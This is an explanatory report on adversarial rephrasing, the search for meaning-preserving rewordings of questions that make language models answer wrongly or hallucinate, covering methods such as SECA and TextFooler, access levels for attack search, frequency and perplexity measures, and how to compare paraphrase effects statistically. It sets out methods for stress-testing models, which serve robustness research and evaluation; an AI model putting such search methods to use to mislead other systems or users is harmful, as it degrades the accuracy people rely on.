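# Adversarial rephrasing: finding rewordings that people understand and language models fail on

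## What adversarial rephrasing is

"What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" are the same question in different words, and the answer is 12. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) use this pair in *SECA* to illustrate a weakness of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A model may answer the first wording correctly and get the second wrong.

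Adversarial rephrasing is the deliberate search for rewordings that people understand and a language model fails on. A researcher starts with a question that the model being tested, called the target model, answers correctly, then tries other ways of asking it and keeps the ones on which the model does worse. A paraphrase selected this way is a searched rewording, while one written without regard to whether the target model fails on it is an ordinary rewording. A model may handle nearly every ordinary rewording of a question and still fail on a searched one.

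### One objective and two constraints

Liang and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem. Let x₀ be the original question, x a candidate rewording and y* a wrong answer that the researcher picks in advance. The search tries to

maximise log P(y* | x), where x asks the same thing as x₀ and x is coherent text.

P(y* | x) is the probability the target model assigns to the wrong answer y* given x. Their questions are multiple-choice, so y* is the letter of the most likely wrong option. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same scheme to questions about a supplied document. They keep the document fixed, reword only the question, and look for answers that depart from the document.

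The first constraint is semantic equivalence, meaning that each question must entail the other and both must have the same correct answer. One statement entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. For questions, this roughly means that whatever answers one also answers the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a text about a running kid, which entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", although "girl" looks like a harmless substitute. The questions must also have the same correct answer because even a synonym can change it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label although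 the two words mean the same thing.

The second constraint is that people can still read the question without trouble. This is a separate requirement because a few typing errors can make a sentence hard to read while leaving its meaning recoverable. Liang and colleagues assume that whatever a suitably instructed language model writes is coherent, and then check the result with a statistic called perplexity, but neither step involves human readers.

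Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text from left to right and assigns each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability given the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of those probabilities, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a rare synonym with a probability of 0.001 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to about 11.2.

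Perplexities in practice are higher. When Sharma and colleagues altered finance questions to mislead Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, two methods that swap individual words produced questions with average perplexities of 400 and 233. Rewordings written by a language model averaged about 71. Liang and colleagues, who compute perplexity with the older model GPT-2, accept perplexities up to 60. A perplexity threshold is valid only for the model used to compute it.

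### Why there is no small change in text

The idea comes from computer vision. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated which direction of change to each pixel of a photograph would increase an image classifier's error. They then shifted every pixel in its own direction by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In the best-known example, the classifier's label changed from panda to gibbon, although a person would still see the same panda. Each change is too small to see, but the effects on the classifier add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by ε × m × n, which can be large for a photograph because it has so many inputs.

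For images, a single limit is therefore enough to keep a change from being noticed. If every pixel changes by less than some small ε, the picture looks the same to a viewer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the phenomenon as a very small measured distance between two pictures. Adversarial changes are often invisible, but *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition doesn't require this. A conspicuous patch that makes a classifier report a toaster also counts.

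Text has no such number. Morris and colleagues observe that two different strings are never indistinguishable, and words don't differ by tiny steps as shades of grey do. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, note that adding a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as "not" does, or make no difference to the task. Counting edited characters ranks the changes to the algebra question in the wrong order. Turning "24 = 2p" into "24 = 3p" takes one edit and changes the answer from 12 to 8, while the "doubling" version replaces most of the sentence and leaves the answer the same.

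Semantic similarity scores have the same problem, because the 2p and 3p questions are similar by almost any standard. Researchers who want equivalence need a person or another model to judge whether the two questions still mean the same thing, and either can make mistakes.

### Other ways of altering a question

Many published attacks on language models change the input in ways that break one of the two constraints or leave the question's wording unchanged. In the table below, the gibberish, the false instruction and the changed number come from Liang and colleagues, and the typing error comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. The distracting text comes from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a set of robustness tests for language models.

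| Alteration | Example | Why it is not a rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | What is t)(?e va%&* of p in 24 = 2p? with@Now"! | Nobody writes like this, and the meaning may be lost |
| Typing error | What haL been the result of this publicity? | The words are damaged, so a failure may come from spelling |
| Instruction to answer wrongly | Respond falsely: What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | A model that gives a wrong answer has done as told |
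| Changed number | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | A different answer is now correct |
| Distracting text | "and true is true", added at the end of a prompt | The original wording is intact, with something irrelevant after it |

Distracting text is the borderline case. One method Sharma and colleagues test adds up to three tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged question. They accept the new question as semantically equivalent, reasoning that the extra tokens add no information, but warn that the method's results are not strictly comparable with those of methods that reword the question.

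### How much of the model the search can see

A search needs a signal that the target model does worse on one wording than another, and the signals available depend on the searcher's access to the model. Sharma and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

A researcher with white-box access has the model itself and can compute gradients, which indicate how changing each token would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output. Goodfellow and colleagues had this access in their work on images.

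Gray-box access gives the researcher the model's output probabilities. These don't show why a wording works, but they do show whether it raises the probability of a wrong answer, say from 2 to 9 per cent. The researcher can then build on that wording even if the model's answer hasn't changed yet.

With black-box access, researchers see only the model's answers, as most users of commercial models do. Sharma and colleagues had a second language model grade each answer against a list of faults, and used the grade to guide their search. They used black-box access for commercial models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the other two levels of access for open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They describe their targets as smaller, non-reasoning models and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

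The labels vary between papers. Jin and colleagues call their setting black-box even though they use the target's confidence scores, which would make it gray-box in this report.

### Early methods, 2018 to 2023

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) changed the structure of sentences. They trained a paraphrasing model on more than 50 million sentence pairs, each made up of an English sentence and a machine translation into English of its Czech counterpart. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of both sentences, so the model could learn to write a paraphrase in a structure chosen beforehand. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

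Iyyer and colleagues tried ten structures per sentence on two classifiers built from LSTMs, a type of neural network older than today's language models. One classifier judged the sentiment of film reviews and the other entailment. At least one paraphrase turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 41.8 per cent of the reviews and 33.8 per cent of the entailment examples. But when crowdworkers labelled a sample of the paraphrases that caused errors, they agreed with the original label only about 77 per cent of the time, so in a good part of the apparent failures the paraphrase may have changed the meaning.

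In the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues moved from rewording single sentences to finding general rules. They generated paraphrases by translating through other languages, kept those that changed a model's prediction, and generalised them into replacements such as "What is" to "What's". They tested a reading-comprehension model, a model that answers questions about pictures, and a sentiment classifier. Some of the rules change very little. Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed the reading-comprehension model's answer from 1,230 km to more than 1,050,000, and the same rule made 3 per cent of that model's correct answers wrong. The rules could also be used to repair a model. When they added examples rewritten by four accepted rules to the picture model's training data, its error rate on questions altered by those rules fell from 12.6 to 1.4 per cent.

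Jin and colleagues went back to replacing single words with a method called TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much that word affects the target model's confidence, then replaces the most influential words with close synonyms, one after another, until the prediction changes. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new sentence must stay above a set level of similarity to the original. They tested TextFooler on five classification tasks and two entailment tasks, against BERT (a language model from 2018) and several older networks. BERT's accuracy on one entailment set fell from 89.4 to 4.0 per cent.

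Those figures looked less convincing after Morris and colleagues re-examined TextFooler. In one film review, it had changed a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". Jin and colleagues had asked people whether the two texts were similar, and got high scores. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and the average reply was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four common word-substitution methods also produce a large fraction of replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

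Zhu and colleagues applied these techniques to large language models, but altered the instruction that comes before the question ("classify the sentiment of this review", for instance) rather than the question itself. One altered instruction could therefore lower performance across a whole dataset. They made 4,788 altered instructions for 8 tasks and 13 datasets, using typing errors, synonyms, appended text and translations from six languages. They report an average performance drop of 39 per cent from word-level changes in their introduction, but 31 and 33 per cent for the two word-level methods in their detailed results. The drop varied far more between models than between methods, averaging 69 per cent for Vicuna-13B and 8 per cent for GPT-4. However, cost kept them from searching against GPT-4 directly, so they tested it with instructions they had found using ChatGPT.

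### One wording per question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually with only one wording for each question. People who use a model word their questions in many different ways. In an article for the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, Liang mentions a student who restates a maths question to make it clearer and a doctor who explains a diagnosis again in simpler language.

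Ribeiro and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out test questions overstates how well a model will do in use, because researchers usually gather test questions in the same way as training questions. For example, they used a model that answers questions about pictures, and its training questions began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", but never with "which". Rewording "What color is the jet?" as "Which color is the jet?" changed the model's answer from gray to white. A test set with the same six openings could not have exposed this problem.

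Another reason to doubt a test score is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and the score can't be used to tell which it did. Rewording a question removes the exact match, although the model may still recognise the question.

A model that answers every benchmark question correctly can still fail on many of them when they are reworded. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on questions about events, places and public figures from ANAH-v2, and all its answers agreed with the supplied text. Their black-box search then found rewordings that made the model answer 24 per cent of those questions incorrectly. Another language model judged both the answers and whether the reworded questions were equivalent to the originals.

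## Deciding what makes a wording unfamiliar to a model

Language models may do worse on wording that was rare in their training text. To test this idea, or use it to search for rewordings that models fail on, researchers first have to decide which aspect of the wording to make rare. They can choose rarer words, change the sentence structure, make the question longer, or switch to another register (the style of a group or occasion, such as legal English or a dialect).

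It is hard to change only one feature of a wording at a time. *Out of Style* (2025), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, includes the question "who stars in the new movie the post". Asked to make it less readable, GPT-4o-mini changed "new movie" to "upcoming cinematic production" and "who stars" to "which individuals have been cast in leading roles". The new question has 16 words instead of 8, rarer vocabulary, a more formal register and a passive verb. Its meaning may also have changed, since a new film can already be in cinemas and an upcoming one can't. If a system fails on the new question, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

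### Words, structure, register and length

To control vocabulary, researchers replace words with synonyms and keep the word order the same. They then look up how often each word occurs in a large collection of text.

Researchers control structure by keeping the words and applying a grammatical change, such as active to passive. They measure structure with a parser, a program that works out which word depends on which. Two common measures are the depth of the resulting tree and the average distance between a word and the word it depends on. Structure alone can make a sentence hard. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Claude correctly answered only 18.0 per cent of the hard questions about plausible sentences at the sixth level of structural complexity, and 58.8 per cent with its reasoning mode on.

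Register has no single measure, so researchers control how they produce it. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used language models to rewrite test questions in the styles of invented people, with instructions not to add or drop information. Another model checked that the correct answers still followed from the text. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) instead applied the grammatical rules of varieties such as Appalachian and Singaporean English. Rules let a researcher list exactly what changed, which is difficult after a free rewrite.

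Length can be measured in words or tokens, and the simplest way to test its effect is to add words that carry no information. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), filler words barely lowered the accuracy of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while typing errors clearly lowered it. Frontier models, including GPT-5.4, showed the same pattern. Extra length by itself therefore seems to do little harm, but this may not apply to long-winded rewordings, because a reader can't skip their extra phrases the way they can skip filler.

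### Two measures of familiarity

Researchers usually estimate familiarity with perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less expected to a language model, or with word frequency.

For closed models, researchers compute perplexity with another model, called the reference model. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) uses a small version of GPT-2 to score personal narratives before and after language models rewrote them. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8. Given a generic instruction to rewrite them, GPT-5.4 lowered the average to 17.7, Claude Sonnet to 20.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.8. If this holds for questions too, researchers who just ask a model for a paraphrase will tend to get more predictable wording, so they have to ask explicitly for unfamiliar wording.

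Frequency estimates start from counts in public text. A widely used software library, wordfreq, gives each word a score on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words. A word with a score of 3 occurs about once in a million words, and each further point means ten times as often. To get from words to sentences, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, take the geometric mean of the word frequencies:

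sfreq(x) = ( f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(x_K) )^(1/K)

Here f(x₁) is the frequency of the first word and K is the number of words. Since Zipf scores are logarithms, this is equivalent to averaging them. A long sentence therefore doesn't count as rarer just because it is long.

One sentence that Lu and colleagues paraphrased begins "Two songs from the movie". The rare version begins "Two musical selections from the cinematic production". The table gives scores for both phrases, treating each word as one token. The numbers are round ones chosen to show the arithmetic, not measured values.

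| Phrase | Zipf scores of the words | Average | Probability of each word given the earlier ones | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two songs from the movie | 6, 5, 7, 8, 5 | 6.2 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 46 |
| Two musical selections from the cinematic production | 6, 5, 4, 7, 8, 4, 5 | 5.6 | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.0001, 0.1 | 122 |

The "cinematic production" phrase is less familiar on both measures. Its typical word is about four times as rare, and its perplexity is more than twice as high. Only perplexity takes context into account. "Selections" has a Zipf score of 4, which means it makes up one word in 100,000, but the imagined model gives it a one in 100 chance after "two musical". Word order doesn't affect the frequency score, so "movie the from songs two" would also average 6.2, but its perplexity would be much higher.

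Lu and colleagues write the relation between the two as

log perplexity(x) = −log sfreq(x) + δ + η

where δ is the average error in the model's estimates of how common the words are, and η is the average effect of context. In the example, the word counts alone would give "Two songs from the movie" a perplexity of about 630, and context brings it down to 46. From this equation Lu and colleagues prove that the more frequent of two paraphrases has the lower perplexity, provided the gap in frequency is large enough to outweigh the error terms. They don't prove that a model will answer it better, and call that step an empirically motivated hypothesis.

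Perplexity can also mislead. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scores a set of generated texts with the open model OLMo2-13B. A text made up of repetitions has one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that uses the word "carrot" to describe a sound has the highest. A single surprising word raises the average most in a short text, so perplexities are easier to compare between wordings of similar length. Recording the values token by token, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does, also lets a researcher check that a rise comes from the words meant to cause it.

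Neither measure directly shows what is in a closed model's training data, because the developer doesn't publish the full text or how many times the model was trained on each part. GPT-2 learned from older and different text, so a phrase it assigns a low probability may be familiar to a current model. Word counts cover only the text that the people counting could collect. Neither measure can show whether a particular benchmark question was in the training data. If it was, the question could be familiar to the model word for word, even if it is full of rare words.

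Lu and colleagues try to better estimate which words are familiar to the target model by asking it to continue the texts in their dataset. They count the words it writes and combine these counts with the public ones, giving extra weight to words that the public counts miss. The added counts reflect only the words the model uses when continuing those texts, and what a model writes may differ from what it was trained on.

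### The same problem in common and rare words

To test whether frequency affects accuracy, Lu and colleagues created paraphrases that differ in frequency from existing test sets, including GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each problem in "less common, more complex words" and ten in "more common, simpler words". They kept the versions with the highest and lowest sentence frequency. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics then compared both versions with the original. Lu and colleagues discarded a problem if any annotator doubted that the meaning was the same, which left 738 of 1,319 problems.

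All the models did better on the common wording. DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.6 per cent of the problems in rare words and 71.5 per cent in common words. The figures were 60.7 and 68.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and 80.5 and 88.8 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues report that whenever one of these models solved the rare version, it also solved the common one, so the gap consists of about 60 problems per model that it solved only in common words. The gap didn't close with size. Across seven Qwen2.5 models it ranged from 4 to 9 points, and the model with 72 billion parameters had a wider gap (7.6 points) than the one with 0.5 billion (5.2). On commonsense questions the differences were smaller, between 1.7 and 2.3 points. All these models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

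This is hard to attribute to frequency because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to make the rare versions more complex as well as less common. The rare maths problems are at grade 6.4 and the common ones at 4.4 by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a school grade from the length of words and sentences. The rare problems also have slightly deeper dependency trees, though both versions are 25 to 26 words long.

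Lu and colleagues compare accuracy on two versions of the same problem, and those versions differ by two school grades on average, so complexity could explain some of the difference in accuracy. They argue that it doesn't, because complexity hardly correlates with frequency across their sentences (−0.08 for school grade), but a weak correlation across the whole set doesn't remove the difference between paired versions.

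For translation, they ran a better check on 144 pairs chosen to have equally deep trees. The common versions still produced better translations, scoring 20.8 against 16.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. This rules out tree depth as the explanation, but not a change of meaning. In one of their published examples, "feral children" who suffered "severe child abuse" become "untamed children" who suffered "intense child exploitation". The reference translates the original sentence, so a model that translates "exploitation" faithfully loses points.

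### Synonyms and sentence structure compared

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed words and structure separately and tested 23 models on both. The models range from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters and include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Their synonym pipeline prompts Llama 3.3 70B to replace words in each test item with suitable synonyms while keeping the meaning and any technical terms. The model must return the new text and a list of its substitutions.

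In the syntax pipeline, a parser first finds the subject, object and other parts of each sentence's main clause. Fixed rules then determine which of eight transformations are possible. For example, a sentence can become passive only if it has a direct object and its main verb isn't "have". Other transformations move a question word or turn "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". If several transformations are possible, the pipeline picks one at random. Llama then applies it, leaving subordinate clauses unchanged.

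Kostić and colleagues applied the pipelines to three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. In AMEGA, the model writes free-text answers about clinical cases, and another model grades them against medical guidelines.

| Benchmark and score | Average change with synonyms | Average change with new syntax |
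|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in percentage points | −7.72 | −1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) in percentage points | −3.38 | −2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | −1.25 | −0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. GPT-5-mini, for instance, scored 80.0 per cent on the original MMLU questions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score by 9.3 points, while changing the syntax lowered it by 1.8.

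The paper's own example gives a reason to be careful with the MMLU figure. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym pipeline changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original terms name psychological theories, and even a student who knew the theories well might not recognise them from the synonyms. The syntax pipeline left all four options unchanged.

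Two other studies suggest that such changes can have large effects. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options of a science test, ARC-Easy, lowered the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by 12 to 13 per cent. Replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by 8 to 14 per cent. *Prompt Engineering* (2025) varies how specific the synonyms are. The largest fall for Mistral-Large 2, 15.4 percentage points, came when every replaceable noun was swapped for a synonym of low specificity, which can remove information that the question needs.

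The two pipelines also make changes of different sizes. The synonym pipeline can replace words throughout an item, while the syntax pipeline makes one change to a main clause, and only where a rule allows it. The synonym rewrites reduced performance more than the syntactic ones, but this doesn't establish that vocabulary matters more than grammar. The two effects are much closer on SQuAD, where the synonym pipeline had to leave the answer in the passage intact.

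Kostić and colleagues measured changes in the models' ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models change places. The ranking barely changed on MMLU (0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with new syntax), even though scores dropped most there, because most of the stronger models lost similar amounts. It changed more on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87). The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed order. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with new syntax.

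Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but fewer on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result arises partly because Llama 3.2 1B scored only 25.7 per cent on the original questions, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall. The pattern fades among stronger models. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points from a score of 66.0, and Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 from 85.5, a smaller proportion of its original score.

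### Rare words in the same grammatical frame

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) controls frequency more tightly, but on a simpler task. It builds on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast, White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives (Zipf 3.5 to 5.5), 1,000 with rare ones (2.4 to 3.2) and 1,000 with very rare ones (1.2 to 2.2).

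All seven base models (models without later training to follow instructions) gave the sentences lower probabilities as the words became rarer. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families. White and Arase had no word counts from the models' training data, but public word counts still predicted which sentences the models would give lower probabilities.

Accuracy was only slightly lower with very rare words than with common ones. The drop was 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 for Gemma 4 31B, with an average of 1.5. Both sentences in a pair became less probable, but the grammatical one usually remained more probable than the other.

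This average hides large differences between types of contrast, which White and Arase found by asking the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. For one type of passive sentence, accuracy fell by 15.1 points on average across six base models. The right answer there depends on the verb. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because people can readjust something but can't flounce it. Accuracy fell by 14.4 points on sentences that leave out the verb's object, and by 17.9 points on a contrast with words like "himself" and "herself", where the right answer may depend on the gender of a rare noun such as "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun.

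Some contrasts became easier with very rare words. In one sentence with common words, about a lieutenant "who had shoved most sergeants", the next word should be "has", to agree with "lieutenant". But "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence, which makes the model more likely to choose "have". In the version with very rare words, the noun before the verb is "zombis", and this effect is weaker. Accuracy on this type of agreement rose by 5.0 points.

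Rare words also break into more tokens. The average sentence grew from 9.7 to 14.0 tokens while staying at just under eight words. White and Arase therefore compared only common and very rare items with nearly the same number of tokens, about a third of the pairs. Accuracy still fell by an average of 2.4 points, so extra tokens don't explain the drop.

People had trouble with some of the same sentences. Three native speakers judged a sample that included eight types of contrast White and Arase had picked because the models declined on them. On these types, the speakers could not decide on 15.6 per cent of the pairs with common words and 32.5 per cent of those with very rare words. More than half of the undecided cases with very rare words were due to words the speakers did not know. When they did decide, they chose correctly 97.7 per cent of the time with common words and 87.7 per cent with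 very rare ones. Counting only items that at least two speakers got right reduced the models' decline on these types from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so part of the decline came from sentences that were hard or unclear for people too.

### Whether rarer wording is harder

None of these designs changes the familiarity of a question and nothing else.

| Design | What it varies | What it holds steady | What else changes |
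|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, maths problems | Word frequency | Number of words; meaning, as judged by three annotators | Reading grade, depth of structure |
| Kostić and colleagues, synonyms | Choice of words | Most of the sentence structure | Precision, technical terms, answer options |
| Kostić and colleagues, syntax | Structure of the main clause | Most of the vocabulary | Order in which information arrives |
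| White and Arase | Frequency of nouns, verbs and adjectives | Grammatical contrast, number of words | Meaning, plausibility, number of tokens |

The synonym pipeline doesn't test rarity, because nothing in it selects rarer words. In the Maslow question, it replaced "imperative" with the more common "crucial". If models did worse on such questions, the cause could be that the wording was new to them, was less precise, or no longer matched a benchmark question they had seen in training.

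White and Arase come closest to isolating word frequency, but their sentences are not paraphrases. "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" has the same demonstrative contrast as "Victoria finds this book" but a different meaning. They also tested models on judging grammar rather than answering questions. Lu and colleagues compare paraphrases of real questions, and their 8-point gap in maths is the best evidence here that common wording helps, although they didn't separate common wording from simple wording.

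The exceptions in *FreqBLiMP* also count against a general rule that rarer words are harder. Rare words hurt performance most where the right choice depended on knowing something about the word itself, and they helped where common words misled models. If questions work the same way, replacing "movie" with "cinematic production" in a maths problem should matter little, because the answer depends on the numbers. Using a rare name for the theory that a question asks about should matter much more. This prediction comes from grammar tests, and the studies of questions described here didn't sort their items in a way that would test it.

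A stricter experiment would use pairs of synonyms that are equally precise and equally familiar to people, and would leave technical terms and answer options unchanged. It would match the two versions for tokens, sentence structure and reading grade. It would also need a target model with searchable training text, so that researchers could count how often each wording occurs there instead of estimating it from other sources. White and Arase propose such counts as the next step for their test.

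## Measuring what ordinary rewording costs

Suppose a search finds rewordings that make a model fail on 20 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. The model would have failed on some of those questions without the search, because it also gets them wrong in unselected paraphrases, or even when asked again in the original wording. If ordinary rewordings already make it fail on 15 per cent of the questions, the search added only 5 points. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of ordinary rewording before they search, using the same model, the same questions and as many wordings per question as the search tries, since each extra wording gives the model another chance to fail.

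### How to run the comparison

One paraphrase per question is too few, because a model may fail on one and answer the next correctly. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. With each paraphrase they added, models gave the same answer to every wording on fewer questions. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order made almost no difference, so the drop wasn't simply due to the later ones being worse.

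The same question can also get different answers by chance, because the software running a language model usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Researchers can remove most of this randomness by having the software always take the most probable token. Otherwise, they have to ask the question in its original wording several times to measure how much the answers vary without any rewording.

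That variation can be large. In ProtectionBench, a test from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models choose which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Li and colleagues put each of 285 questions to DeepSeek V4 Pro four times in identical words, without fixed decoding, and its choice varied on 35 per cent of them. A researcher who had asked each question once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase would have attributed many of these switches to the paraphrase.

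The last step is to compare the answers question by question instead of comparing two overall scores. McNemar's test does this using only the questions where the two wordings led to different results. If b questions are right only in the original wording and c only in the paraphrase, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the wording made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that when 14,000 questions are reworded, a model gets 900 wrong that it had got right, and 600 right that it had got wrong. Its accuracy falls by 2.1 percentage points and χ² is 60. With only 140 questions, and 9 and 6 such changes, accuracy still falls by 2.1 points but χ² is 0.6, so the fall could easily be chance.

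McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. Many ProtectionBench questions repeat another question's scene with a different animal or person, so Li and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related questions.

### Mean, best-case and worst-case accuracy

When a model has answered every question in several wordings, there is more than one way to calculate its accuracy. Mean accuracy is the average over all the wordings. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording, and worst-case accuracy is the share it answers correctly in every wording tried. The table shows invented results for five questions, each asked in four wordings.

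| Question | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B | Rewording C | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 of 4 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | |

The mean accuracy is 60 per cent, the best-case accuracy is 80 per cent (all but question 5) and the worst-case accuracy is 20 per cent (only question 1). Testing the model with any single wording would also give 60 per cent, but would not show that three of the five results depend on the wording and one is wrong under every wording.

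Some papers use "worst case" differently. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), worst-case accuracy is the score on the hardest altered version of the whole test. In the table, that would be 60 per cent, the lowest column score.

### Studies that find a drop

C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector) checks how much a model's score depends on a benchmark's exact wording. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase every question and left the answer options unchanged. For instance, "The coronal suture joins the?" became "The coronal suture connects which bones?" They then used McNemar's test to compare each model's results on the original and rephrased questions. They tested 32 models in all. They report that accuracy on MMLU dropped noticeably for 22 of 27 open models (1 to 27 billion parameters)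 on one rephrased version and for 20 on another.

The study's best-known result, an average fall of 2.75 per cent on MMLU, leaves out the models whose results didn't change significantly. Across all the models, the average fall was 2.15 per cent on that version and 1.87 per cent on the other. The instructions also allowed distracting phrases, so some of the fall may not come from rewording. Larger models lost more, from about 1.3 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 3.3 per cent at 27 billion on the line that Cohen-Inger and colleagues fitted to their results. They interpret this as overfitting to the benchmark, which would include contamination, but the size of a fall isn't enough to establish its cause.

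In C-BOD, a higher distortion setting, µ, doesn't reliably produce a stronger rewording. The setting is supposed to run from a few synonyms (0.1) to completely reformulated questions (1.5), but in practice it is the temperature of the rephrasing model, which controls how random the model's word choices are, not how much it changes. For MMLU, Cohen-Inger and colleagues also used a different model at each setting, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 0.5 and DeepSeek 3 at 1.0, and the version made at 0.5 was less similar to the original questions (0.83 against 0.88 on an automatic similarity score). For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini did all the rephrasing, and similarity fell only from 0.954 at 0.5 to 0.942 at 1.5.

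Lunardi and colleagues used five paraphrases per question instead of one and also found that most models do worse. They tested 34 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they made 1,000 versions of the test by randomly choosing a wording for each question, either the original or one of its five paraphrases, and compared each model's original score with its scores on these versions. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original questions than on the typical mixed version, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored lower. These counts don't show how much the scores changed. A model gets nearly the same score on every random version of a test with thousands of questions, so even a small drop is enough to put it among the 28.

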